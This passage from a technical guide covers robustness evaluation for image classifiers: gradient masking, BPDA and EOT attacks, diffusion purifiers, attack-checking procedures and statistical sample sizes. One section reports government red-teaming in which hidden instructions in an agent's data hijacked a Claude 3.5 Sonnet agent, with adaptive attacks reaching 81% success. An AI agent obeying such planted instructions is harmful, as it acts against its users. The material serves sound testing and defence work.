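Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, avoid this problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real model forwards, but on the backward pass it replaces the function causing the problem with a similar smooth one. Rounding barely changes x, so the replacement here can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The approximate gradient of the score is then −2, so the attack raises x and reaches the failure in four steps of 0.01.

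Another remedy is to estimate the slope from the outputs alone:

$$\frac{s(x+h)-s(x-h)}{2h}.$$

With h = 0.05, the scores at 0.47 and 0.37 are −0.1 and 0.1, and the estimate is −2. With h = 0.01, both scores are 0.1 and the estimate is zero, so h has to be large enough to cross a jump. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, a version of this method that shifts all the input values at once in random directions.

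Thermometer encoding is a defence that turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Combined with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031. BPDA lowered that to 30%, which is worse than the 47% Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training without the encoding. The model had learned to resist only the weak attack used in its training.

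A gradient can also exist and still be misleading. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps between many small regions, and the gradient describes only the region containing the current picture. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around the picture to recover the broader slope. Their attack reduced the adversarially trained version's robust accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

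Long computations have a similar effect. If each stage shrinks the gradient by a fifth, 100 stages leave about two ten-billionths of it. PixelDefend, which cleans a picture with a generative model before classifying it, had this problem. Athalye and colleagues bypassed the cleaning stage with BPDA and reduced the claimed accuracy under attack from 46% to 9%. Uesato and colleagues attacked their own version of PixelDefend with SPSA and got about 10%. Because the two methods are unrelated, their similar results are good evidence that the original robustness came from the shrunken gradients.

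### Saturated losses

Multiplying a classifier's scores by 100 can make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero (see the discussion of PGD's loss). Some defences cause this by accident. Tramèr and colleagues examined one that gave its top class a score near 0 and the others scores near −200, a gap wide enough to have the same effect. Dividing the scores by a constant lowered robust accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The model picks the nearest of several fixed class centres, so Tramèr and colleagues wrote a loss that moves the picture's features towards a wrong centre, which lowered robust accuracy to under 0.5%.

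Harmless-looking code can make a gradient-based attack fail. The function log(exp(z)) equals z and has a derivative of 1, but at z = −200 the computer rounds exp(z) to zero, takes the logarithm of zero and gets no usable derivative. A defence based on error-correcting codes contained a similar sequence of operations and had a reported robust accuracy of 57%. Removing those operations and using a better loss reduced the accuracy to below 20%, and targeted runs with restarts reduced it to below 5%.

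No single loss is safe. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, ran Auto-PGD with both of AutoAttack's losses on several defences, using 100 pictures each. These are the robust accuracies for three of them:

| Defence | Cross-entropy | DLR | Attack repaired by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 3% | 68% | 1% |
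| Deep Neural Rejection | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The DLR loss divides by a difference between scores. Deep Neural Rejection gives an unfamiliar input scores that are nearly equal, so this difference is close to zero. Anyone who attacked with only one of the two losses would have badly misjudged at least one of these models.

### Models that answer at random

Some defences resize the picture by a random amount, delete random pixels or switch off random neurons. The gradient then differs from one pass to the next, and a single draw may point almost anywhere. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over n draws r₁, …, rₙ of the model's randomness:

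$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x),y\big).$$

The toy cat classifier, which adds up 3,072 values with plus and minus signs, illustrates the effect of averaging n gradient draws. Suppose the gradient for each value has a mean of 1 in the correct direction, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 5. The average of n draws then has the right sign with probability Φ(0.2√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With exact gradients, one step of 0.03 lowers the score by 92.

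| Draws averaged | Values moved the right way | Expected drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 15 |
| 10 | 74% | 44 |
| 20 | 81% | 58 |
| 40 | 90% | 73 |
| 100 | 98% | 88 |

A picture with a score of 50 would probably pass this step with 10 draws and fail it with 20, even though the model is the same.

ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels from a picture and reconstructs it. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it with 200 steps of PGD and BPDA. When they used 40 random draws per step instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 35% to 15% for the standard version and from 50% to 32% for the adversarially trained one. The original evaluation had used many restarts, but restarts don't help much when every step of every run follows a noisy gradient.

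Taking many small steps can partly replace averaging over many draws, because the noise also averages out over the steps. Uesato and colleagues attacked a defence that resizes and pads pictures at random, using a fresh draw at each step, and its accuracy dropped from 36% to 1%. The defence's creators had attacked a fixed set of 21 patterns and called an attack on many more "computationally impossible".

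More draws can't remove the effect of randomness entirely. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, proved that for a linear classifier an attack δ fails exactly when, for every wrong class, either δ points away from that class's boundary or

$$\frac{m}{\|\nabla m\|_2\cos\alpha}>\|\delta\|_2.$$

Here m is the right class's lead over the wrong one, and α is the angle between δ and the best direction for the draws the model makes at test time. Suppose the lead is 2 and its gradient has length 4. A change of size 0.5 in the best direction reaches the boundary, but a change at 60° to that direction needs a size of 1. Averaging more draws shrinks the angle, though not to zero, because the attacker cannot know which draws the model will make next.

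Testers also have to say what counts as a failure. Suppose a model misclassifies a certain altered picture 30% of the time, so its average accuracy on that picture is 70%. Athalye and colleagues sometimes counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. By that standard, an attack with this picture would succeed about six times in a million. An attacker who can submit the picture ten times and needs only one error would succeed 97% of the time. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied misclassified unaltered pictures on 5% to 10% of passes, so an attacker could succeed by repeatedly submitting the original.

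### Diffusion purification

The randomised defences that need the most computation use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The defence adds random noise to the picture, uses the model to clean it over several steps, and then classifies the result. An attack has to repeat all the cleaning steps for every random draw.

Researchers still use very different search budgets for these defences. The table compares settings from *Divide and Conquer* (2025), *MANI-Pure* (2025), *TARO* (2026) and *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026).

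| Evaluation | Draws per step | Steps | Gradient estimates per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Divide and Conquer* (PGD) | 20 | 200 | 4,000 |
| *TARO* | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification* | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| *MANI-Pure* | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The audio study chose its settings as a compromise between attack strength and the amount of computation, which doesn't show that eight draws are enough. These papers also use different models and gradient methods, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the draws. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) warns that reported robustness can depend on how many times the purifier runs and on whether the tester keeps the last point of the search or the one with the highest loss. It also notes that diffusion defences have lost substantial robustness under stronger attacks,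 and offers a way to compute exact gradients without memory use growing with the number of cleaning steps. Approximate gradients remain common, and *NADD* (2026), which averages 20 draws, uses them wherever it can't compute the full gradient.

The choice of gradient can determine the result. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a diffusion purifier that did no better than random noise, because the gradients carried no usable signal. A second attack succeeded, with an estimated worst-case robustness of 14.1% after 100 steps, and took two days on two A100 GPUs. For the ME-Net model, going from one draw to 40 strengthened the attack by 18 to 20 points. A similar error is quite possible with a purifier until a tester has doubled the draws and seen no change.

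### The record of overturned defences

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues re-tested five defences and reduced the accuracy of four to 10% or below. One of the four was a denoiser that had won a competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference. It had kept 75% accuracy in a supposedly white-box test that attacked the classifier without the denoiser. When the attack included the denoiser, ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 0%.

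Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove their claims.

By 2020 most creators of defences were designing adaptive attacks, which are made for the particular defence under test. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they selected. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every defence of the period was broken. Accuracy under attack did not always fall to zero. For one classifier, built from a separate detector for each class, it fell from 55% to 37%.

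That classifier had no obvious masking, but its creators attacked it using a loss that didn't match the attacker's goal. The attack tried to raise this loss, which was the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the right class scores 5 and the wrong ones 3 and 2. Adding 4 to every score raises the loss from 3 to 7, but the right class still has the highest score, 9. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised the score of one wrong class relative to the others.

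*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that defences are still being proposed and then broken. It notes that adversarial training has held up but scales poorly to large models and protects only against the kinds of change used in training.

### Adapting the attack to a language model

The effect is just as large for language models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, for hijacking, in which instructions hidden in its data lead it to do something harmful. The agent used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted known attacks well. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A team working with the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model,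 and the best succeeded 81% of the time.

The team developed its attacks on one random subset of tasks and measured them on others, so the 81% does not come from tuning to the test cases. The attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. The model is now old and the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show how much testing with only a fixed set of known attacks can understate a risk. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the same pattern across a range of published defences for language models.

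### A procedure for checking an attack

Carlini and colleagues published a long checklist in 2019, and Pintor and colleagues later turned part of it into automatic measurements. Combined, they give a procedure for image classifiers:

1. Compute the gradient at about ten of the original pictures. If it is zero or the computation returns an error, PGD has nothing to follow. Use the raw scores in the loss, or BPDA.
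2. Measure how much the loss varies very close to each picture. Pintor and colleagues take 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 and average the relative change. If the loss is 2.0 at the picture and typically differs by 0.5 nearby, the result is 25%. Anything from 10% up means the attack should average its gradients.
3. For a randomised model, fix the random numbers and attack that version. If the attack still fails, something other than the randomness is probably wrong with it. Then restore the randomness and increase the draws until the result stops changing.
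4. Run the full attack and keep the best point from each run. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four widely used software libraries returned the last point, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. For one defence, this hid successes on 33% of the pictures.
5. Plot the best loss so far against the number of steps. It should rise and then level off. If it rises by 2.0 in total and by 0.1 in the last ten steps, those steps account for 5% of the gain. Pintor and colleagues treat 1% or more as a sign that the search stopped too early.
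6. Double the steps and add restarts. If more pictures fail, the search budget was too small.
7. Check any stand-in. If the attack replaced part of the model, its successes must also fool the real one. If they don't, the stand-in is too different.
8. Raise ε. Robust accuracy should keep falling, and with no limit the attack should succeed on every picture. If it doesn't, the search is getting stuck.
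9. Run a black-box attack, and try 100,000 or so random changes on a sample of pictures. If these break pictures that the white-box attack did not, the gradients are probably masked.

The eighth check works because an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey picture one label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy under attack can be at most 10%. The paper that introduced the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% at this limit. It cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, but a curve that ends so far above the 10% maximum is evidence of masking.

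Thermometer encoding fails the ninth check because adversarial examples made on a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. An adversarially trained model that Uesato and colleagues tested passes the check. SPSA reduced its accuracy to 51% and PGD to 47%, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. Passing this check means little for a randomised model, because black-box attacks usually work poorly against random outputs too.

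Pintor and colleagues applied their indicators to seven defences with flawed evaluations. Fixing the faults the indicators flagged lowered robust accuracy from between 32% and 95% to between 0% and 9%. The indicators flagged no faults for an undefended model or an adversarially trained one. These results are encouraging, but the seven defences were already known to be broken, so the experiment doesn't show how often the indicators would catch a new kind of fault.

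A warning doesn't prove that the reported figure is wrong. On six published robust models, Auto-PGD with no limit on perturbation size failed on at least two of ten pictures, and Pintor and colleagues called all six evaluations unreliable. The searches were getting stuck, but only a better attack or a proof can show whether they also missed adversarial examples within 8/255.

### What passing the checks leaves open

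Ensemble Diversity shows that an attack can pass a check and still be too weak. PGD with 250 steps left a robust accuracy of 10%, and more steps did not change it. The number of steps was therefore sufficient according to the sixth check, but restarts and a different attack reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

A model could also pass every check and still have failures that the attack misses. If its loss rises smoothly towards a wrong answer well outside the limit, the gradients are useful, the loss levels off at the edge of the allowed region, and an attack without a limit always succeeds. The same model could have a small pocket of wrong answers inside the limit, with no slope in the loss leading to it. If the pocket fills a trillionth of the region, 100,000 random changes have a one in ten million chance of hitting it. PGD likewise missed every failure built into SoundnessBench.

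Tramèr and colleagues propose an informal "no free lunch" rule that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. The checks only look for known faults in the attacks that the tester ran. For the same reason, they argue that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand. AutoAttack had covered four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly broke two that they broke completely.

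### Comparing models after adaptive attacks

Adaptive attacks make models harder to compare. If each model faces a different attack, a gap of five points may reflect the skill of the attackers. A fixed attack avoids this problem but measures only resistance to that attack, so a model with masked gradients can rank first while having no robustness.

The norm, ε and the attacker's access should stay the same across attacks. Each attack then gives an upper bound on the same robust accuracy, so the results can be combined. Carlini and colleagues recommend doing this picture by picture. Suppose one attack breaks pictures 1 to 4 out of ten, and another breaks pictures 3 to 7. Their separate estimates of robust accuracy are 60% and 50%, but together they break seven pictures, which lowers the estimate to 30%.

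A tester can run a standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack on every model, add an adaptive attack designed for each one, and publish both results. If an adaptive attack also works on the other models, it should be run on them too. If a later attack lowers a published result, comparisons should use the lower figure. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence whose claimed accuracy of 99% was shown to be wrong when a later attack reduced it to 80%.

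A model with 45% accuracy after years of determined attacks may well be more robust than one with 50% after an afternoon of attacks, because both numbers are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Reporting the attacks tried, including the ones that failed, at least lets readers see how unequal the effort was.

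## How many random draws and how many test inputs

Every sample-based test requires choosing how many inputs to test, and a random-case test also requires choosing how many random draws to make around each input. Both are sample sizes for estimating a proportion, so the same calculation works for both.

### The uncertainty of a proportion

Suppose a model withstands an attack on k of n test pictures, chosen at random from a larger population. The measured robust accuracy is p̂ = k/n. If n is fairly large and p̂ is not close to 0 or 1, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

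$$\hat p\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

If many testers each drew their own n pictures and calculated this interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the figure for the whole population. For a measured 60%, the margin is 9.6 percentage points with 100 pictures, 3.0 with 1,000 and 1.0 with 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures.

The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which pictures were chosen, not for a weak attack. The Ensemble Diversity defence was reported to have 48% robust accuracy, but a better attack reduced this to 0%. With 1,000 pictures, the interval around 48% would have run from 45% to 51%. Testing more pictures would have narrowed the interval without correcting the error.

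Testing more pictures also leaves less computation for a stronger attack on each one. AutoAttack uses about 9,700 queries on each picture it fails to break. At a robust accuracy of 60%, the surviving pictures alone take about 5.8 million queries in a test of 1,000 pictures and 58 million in a test of 10,000. A margin of error of three points is usually the smaller problem, since weak attacks have overstated robust accuracy by tens of points, so it makes sense to strengthen the attack on 1,000 pictures before moving to 10,000.

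### When a gap between two models means something

Suppose model A has a measured robust accuracy of 63% and model B 60%. If each faced its own 1,000 pictures, the margin on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.63\times0.37}{1000}+\frac{0.60\times0.40}{1000}}\approx 4.3\text{ points}.$$

The gap of three points could easily be chance.

Testing both models on the same pictures removes much of this uncertainty, because a picture that both models withstand, or that both fail, doesn't favour either. Only the disagreements matter. Write b for the number of pictures that only A withstands and c for the number that only B withstands. The measured difference is (b − c)/n, with a margin of about

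$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

If b is 65 and c is 35, the difference is again three points, but the margin is now under two points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If b is 215 and c is 185, the models disagree on 400 pictures, the margin is 3.9 points, and the same difference is inconclusive. Pairing helps most when the models fail on mostly the same pictures.

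Five of the CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested had robust accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8% at the standard ℓ2 limit. For two models 1.6 points apart on the same 1,000 pictures, a paired comparison would show a difference only if their results differed on at most 66 pictures. A leaderboard of twenty models also has 190 pairs to compare, and if all the models were equally robust, tests at the 95% level would still report a difference for about nine or ten pairs.

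### Estimating a distance

A tester who has measured how large a change each picture tolerates can report a quantile of these distances instead of the share of pictures that are robust at one ε. *Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, uses the perturbation size that all but a small share of correctly classified pictures withstand (5% in the experiments).

Sorting the distances is one way to get a confidence interval for the 5% quantile. With 100 pictures, the number of distances below the true quantile averages 5 and lies between 2 and 10 about 95% of the time, so the 95% interval runs from the second-smallest distance to the eleventh-smallest. This method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it uses only the order of the values.

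The other method assumes that the logarithms of the distances follow a bell curve. Every picture then helps to estimate the curve's centre and width, which determine the quantile. Kielhöfer and colleagues compared the methods on three small digit classifiers, drawing 1,000 random samples at each sample size. The bell-curve method needed about 100 pictures to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, while sorting needed at least 200. Bosman and colleagues reported that their verifier took three and a half hours per picture. At that rate, using 100 fewer pictures saves about two weeks of processor time per network.

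The saving depends on the assumption, which most adversarially trained networks did not meet in the earlier study by Bosman and colleagues. The sorting method also has a weakness when there are few pictures. With 20 pictures, there is a 36% chance that none of the distances is below the true 5% quantile, so that even the smallest distance overestimates it. At least 72 pictures are needed to bring that chance below 2.5%.

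Kielhöfer and colleagues recommend adding pictures until the two networks' intervals no longer overlap. Each repeated check gives the intervals another chance to separate by luck, so a tester who does this should use somewhat wider intervals. In their experiments, both methods left an overlap more often than they chose the wrong network.

### Drawing changes at random around one picture

The formula for the interval breaks down when no draw fails, because p̂(1 − p̂) is then zero and so is the margin. An exact calculation is just as easy. If a picture's true failure rate is p, then n independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Rates that make this probability less than 5% are implausible, which leaves

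$$p\;\le\;1-0.05^{1/n}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{n}.$$

If n random draws produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The bound is therefore 0.3% after 1,000 draws, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million. Raising the confidence to 99.9% replaces the 3 with 6.9, so the same bound takes 2.3 times as many draws. Lowering the bound tenfold at the same confidence takes ten times as many.

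A tester who wants to estimate the average failure rate over all pictures should use many pictures, with few draws around each. Suppose one picture in ten fails on half of its draws and the rest never fail, so the average is 5%. Making 1,000 draws around each of 10 pictures gives a standard error of 4.7 points, because the result depends on how many fragile pictures are among the ten. Making 10 draws around each of 1,000 pictures uses the same total number of draws and gives a standard error of 0.5 points. But ten draws are far too few to bound the failure rate of any particular picture.

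Random draws also have to be valid images. In *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, Downing and Bultan sampled changes under an ℓ2 limit without checking the range of the pixel values. Every draw around a handwritten digit was invalid, because most pixels in a digit image are fully black or white and a random change pushes many of them out of range. On CIFAR-10, about half the draws were invalid.

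They tried two remedies. Both first reversed any change that would push an already black or white pixel out of range. The first then discarded the draws that were still invalid, which were 98.5% of all draws on digits. The second clipped each remaining out-of-range value to the nearest allowed one, which kept every draw and found more than twice as many failures in two hours on one digit network. But clipping changes the distribution, so a statistical bound calculated from clipped draws holds only for the clipped distribution, not the uniform one.

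### Why so many draws can miss a nearby failure

Even a very low bound on the failure rate is little evidence about the worst case. Suppose a classifier has a flat decision boundary at a distance of ε/2 from a CIFAR-10 picture, which is a point in 3,072 dimensions, and the ℓ2 limit is ε. An attacker can reach the boundary by going only half as far as the limit allows, whereas a random test draws a change of length exactly ε in a random direction.

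The draw crosses the boundary only if its component towards the boundary is more than half its length. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction spreads its length over all the values, and a typical component is 1/√3072 of the total, or about 1.8%. Half is about 28 times the typical size. The probability of crossing is at most

$$\left(1-\tfrac14\right)^{3071/2}\approx 10^{-192}.$$

Random sampling would not find this failure with any feasible number of draws. The gradient of a linear score is perpendicular to the boundary, so a single step of length ε along the gradient crosses the boundary.

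Sampling from the whole region instead of its surface doesn't help, since almost all the volume lies near the surface. Downing and Bultan calculate that in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an image of a handwritten digit, 86% of the volume of a ball of radius 4 lies more than 3.99 from the centre. In their experiments, sampling the surface and sampling the whole ball found nearly the same number of failures.

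Several methods get more information from random samples than a count of failures gives, by using the model's scores, its gradients or an attack on each sample.

### Multi-level splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate very small failure rates by breaking them into a chain of larger ones. Let s(x) be the highest wrong score minus the right class's score, so that an input fails when s reaches zero. Their method, adaptive multi-level splitting, works like this:

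1. Draw N changes at random and calculate s for each.
2. Find the level that a share ρ of the draws reach, for example the top tenth.
3. Discard the other draws and refill the sample with copies of those that reached the level.
4. Move each copy by M small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level. (The steps follow the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which keeps the sample representative of the region above the level.)
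5. Repeat until the level reaches zero, and multiply the shares together.

With ρ = 0.1, splitting needs six levels to estimate a failure rate of one in a million, since 0.1⁶ is 10⁻⁶. The paper's main settings were N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, so each round of moves takes up to 10 million forward passes. Estimating a rate of 10⁻⁶ therefore takes roughly 60 million passes, and a rate of 10⁻¹² roughly 120 million. Plain sampling would need 3 trillion draws to bound a rate at 10⁻¹², but only 3 million to bound one at 10⁻⁶, which is fewer than splitting uses at these settings. For rates around one in a million, splitting is useful only if the tester wants an estimate of the rate and not just an upper limit.

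Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. A verifier had already checked 500 properties of this network and found that 172 could be violated. Splitting found a violation for all 172 and took about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight and took about three minutes per property.

Varying N between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference. ρ needed more care, because values of 0.25 and 0.5 biased the estimates for rare failures. M, the number of steps, matters more as the input grows. On handwritten digits, 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy, while CIFAR-10 images needed more. If M is too small, the copies stay close to their parents and the sample no longer represents the region. A tester can check for this by doubling M and seeing whether the estimate changes.

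If no failure exists, the level never reaches zero, so the tester also sets a smallest failure rate of interest, P_min. The method stops and reports zero once its estimate falls below P_min. In one experiment P_min was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Even with a threshold that small, the failure across the flat boundary would count as zero, because its probability is below 10⁻¹⁹⁰. Webb and colleagues accept that their method may not suit cases with an effective adversary, where the distance to the closest failure can matter more than how common failures are. A reported zero also has no stated confidence level, because the result depends on how well the random steps explored the region.

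### PROVERO

PROVERO does give a stated confidence. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, built it to decide whether a failure rate p is below a threshold, using only black-box access. The tester sets three numbers:

- the threshold θ, the highest failure rate that the tester accepts
- the error η, which sets the width of a grey zone above the threshold
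- δ, the largest acceptable probability of a wrong answer

If p is at most θ, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If p is above θ + η, it returns "no", again with probability at least 1 − δ. If p is in between, it may return either answer.

The obvious approach is to estimate p to within η/2 and compare the estimate with the threshold. By the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, 12 ln(1/δ)/η² draws are enough. With η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that is over 55 million. The number of draws doesn't depend on p, although far fewer are enough to tell that a rate of 30% is above a threshold of 10%.

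PROVERO therefore starts with easier questions. To tell whether p is below θ₁ or above θ₂, it needs

$$N=\frac{\left(\sqrt{3\theta_1}+\sqrt{2\theta_2}\right)^2}{(\theta_2-\theta_1)^2}\,\ln\frac1\delta$$

draws. With δ = 0.01, telling 0.15 from 0.25 takes about 870 draws, while telling 0.100 from 0.101 takes about 4.6 million. PROVERO tests wide intervals on either side of the threshold and halves them until one settles the matter. It divides δ among the tests so that the total chance of error stays within the limit. In an example with p = 0.3, θ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, it needs 4,246 draws.

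The saving is smaller when p is close to the threshold. For VGG16, a large photograph classifier, PROVERO used about 660,000 draws per picture with θ and η both at 0.001. A "yes" at these settings means that p is at most 0.002 with 99% confidence. If no draw fails, about 2,300 draws support the same conclusion by the exact calculation above. PROVERO needs some of the extra draws to guarantee a "yes" even when the failure rate is just under θ and a few draws fail, and it needs others because the Chernoff bound is loose. A tester who expects no failures can use the exact calculation instead of PROVERO.

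Baluta and colleagues also measured what they call a picture's adversarial hardness, the largest perturbation limit at which PROVERO still returns "yes" with θ at 0.001. Its correlation with the smallest limit at which PGD succeeded, calculated over 25 pictures per network, averaged 0.86 across 38 networks. Pictures that are fragile under random noise thus tend to be fragile under attack as well, although the correlation was only 0.58 for Inception-v3, a large photograph classifier. A high correlation means that the two measures order the pictures similarly, but the distances themselves can still differ by a factor of order √d, as Franceschi and colleagues showed.

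### CLEVER and the steepest slope

Another approach uses samples to estimate the worst case itself. Let g(x) be the right class's score minus a rival's. If g is 2 at the original picture and never falls by more than 4 per unit of distance, the rival cannot catch up within a distance of 0.5. The steepest slope in a region is called the local Lipschitz constant, L, and the general bound is

$$r^*(x)\;\ge\;\min\left(\frac{g(x)}{L},\,R\right),$$

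where R is the radius of the region in which L holds. With several rivals, the smallest of their bounds applies. The network with two neurons from earlier has a score of 0.9 at the original input and a steepest slope of 2. This gives a lower bound of 0.45, which is correct but below the true distance of 0.7.

Jordan (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved that even approximating L is intractable in general, and gave an exact method based on mixed-integer programming. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate L by sampling and call their score CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness).

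CLEVER calculates the length of the gradient at random points within R and keeps the largest value from each batch. The largest value seen will usually be below the true maximum, so CLEVER extrapolates by fitting a reverse Weibull curve to the batch maxima and taking the curve's upper end as L. According to extreme value theory, the maxima of large batches, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three families of distributions, and one of these, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end.

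The usual settings are 500 batches of 1,024 points and R = 5, which require 512,000 forward and 512,000 backward passes per image and target class. If each pass counts as a query, the total is just over a million, about a hundred times the 9,700 that AutoAttack uses on an image it can't break. A larger R includes more gradients in the search, which tends to lower the score. The score can't exceed R, so a smaller R lowers the maximum possible score.

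The fit looked good on nearly all the pictures tested, but the scores were not always lower bounds. For up to 25% of the pictures tested on Inception-v3, the CLEVER score was larger than the ℓ2 size of a change that an attack had found to fool the classifier, so it could not be a lower bound. The share was at most 4% for two other photograph classifiers. Weng and colleagues note that the errors on Inception-v3 were fairly small.

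Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER's estimate of a bound is not itself a bound. His counterexample places a staircase function in front of a fragile network, like the rounding step that stopped PGD earlier. Random points almost never land on a jump, so CLEVER estimates a slope of zero and gives the highest possible score to a model that is still fragile. A staircase violates CLEVER's assumption that the slope is finite, but Goodfellow showed that CLEVER still overestimates robustness when very steep ramps replace the jumps and the assumption holds.

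Random sampling can miss a steep slope even when the function is not a staircase. If a steep patch takes up a millionth of the region, there is a 60% chance that 512,000 random points all miss it. The fitted curve extrapolates only from the sampled slopes, so it can't account for a patch that every point missed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* by applying BPDA, which ignores a troublesome step when calculating gradients. They tested a photograph classifier with two such steps in front of it, coarser colour levels and JPEG compression. The average score for the closest rival class fell from 0.142 to 0.102 and 0.115 respectively, so the masking no longer inflated it. This answers the counterexample if the tester knows that the step is there, but it doesn't answer Goodfellow's further complaint that CLEVER gives no warning when numerical rounding causes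 the same effect inside the network.

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared CLEVER with a method whose bounds on L are proven, and found CLEVER's estimates of L only about 1% too low on average. However, one estimate was about 127, while the values at all other stages of the same network's training were below 4, and only the proven method could establish that it was wrong. CLEVER is therefore a reasonable way to rank models with well-behaved gradients, but a tester should not report its score as a guaranteed distance.

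### Certifying a model over a whole population

Blohm and colleagues draw s pictures at random and record two numbers for each. The first is the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its answer. The second is the distance to the nearest failure according to a local check, such as PGD or a verifier. To predict the model's robustness on a new picture with a confidence of 0.9, for example, the tester looks up the smallest distance among sampled pictures with a confidence of at least 0.9. The guarantee covers new pictures from the same source, grouped by the model's confidence.

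This works if the sample leaves no sizeable gap. Consider every possible pair of a confidence c and a distance r, and the set of pictures that are at least as confident as c but less robust than r. An ε-net is a sample that contains at least one picture from every such set with a probability of at least ε. Since ε already stands for the perturbation limit here, write τ for this probability. A random sample is a τ-net with probability at least 1 − δ if

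$$s\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\tau\ln 2}\left(\ln\frac1\delta+2\ln(2s)-\ln\left(1-e^{-s\tau/8}\right)\right).$$

The sample size s appears on both sides of the inequality, so the tester solves for it numerically. The factor 2 in front of ln(2s) is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the sets are. It is 2 because two thresholds define each set, whatever the number of pixels or the size of the network.

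With τ = 0.0001 and an error probability of 0.005 for this step, the formula gives 989,534 pictures. If the tester had fixed one pair of c and r in advance, about 53,000 pictures without a counterexample would have been enough. With the larger sample, about nineteen times the size, the statement holds for all pairs at once, so the tester can read off any confidence level afterwards.

The guarantee holds "probably" and "approximately". "Probably" refers to the chance δ that the sample was unlucky, which is 1% for the whole procedure in these experiments. "Approximately" means that some confident pictures may be less robust than the table predicts. In the group of pictures at or above a given confidence level, the share of these exceptions is less than τ/p_min, where p_min is the smallest share of all pictures that the group may make up. With p_min = 0.01, up to 1% of a group can be exceptions,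 and an attacker who can choose which picture to alter would look for them.

The local check also limits the guarantee, since a certificate based on PGD concerns the distance at which PGD finds a failure, which can be greater than the distance to the nearest one. A verifier avoids this problem but takes longer per picture, so Blohm and colleagues relaxed τ to 0.0025 and p_min to 0.05 for their verifier runs. This reduced the sample to 31,635 pictures and raised the allowed share of exceptions to 5%. Even so, a run took about four hours on a digit classifier with 1.7 million parameters. The PGD version took between 39 minutes and about five hours on a CIFAR-10 network with 9.5 million parameters, depending on how the network was trained.

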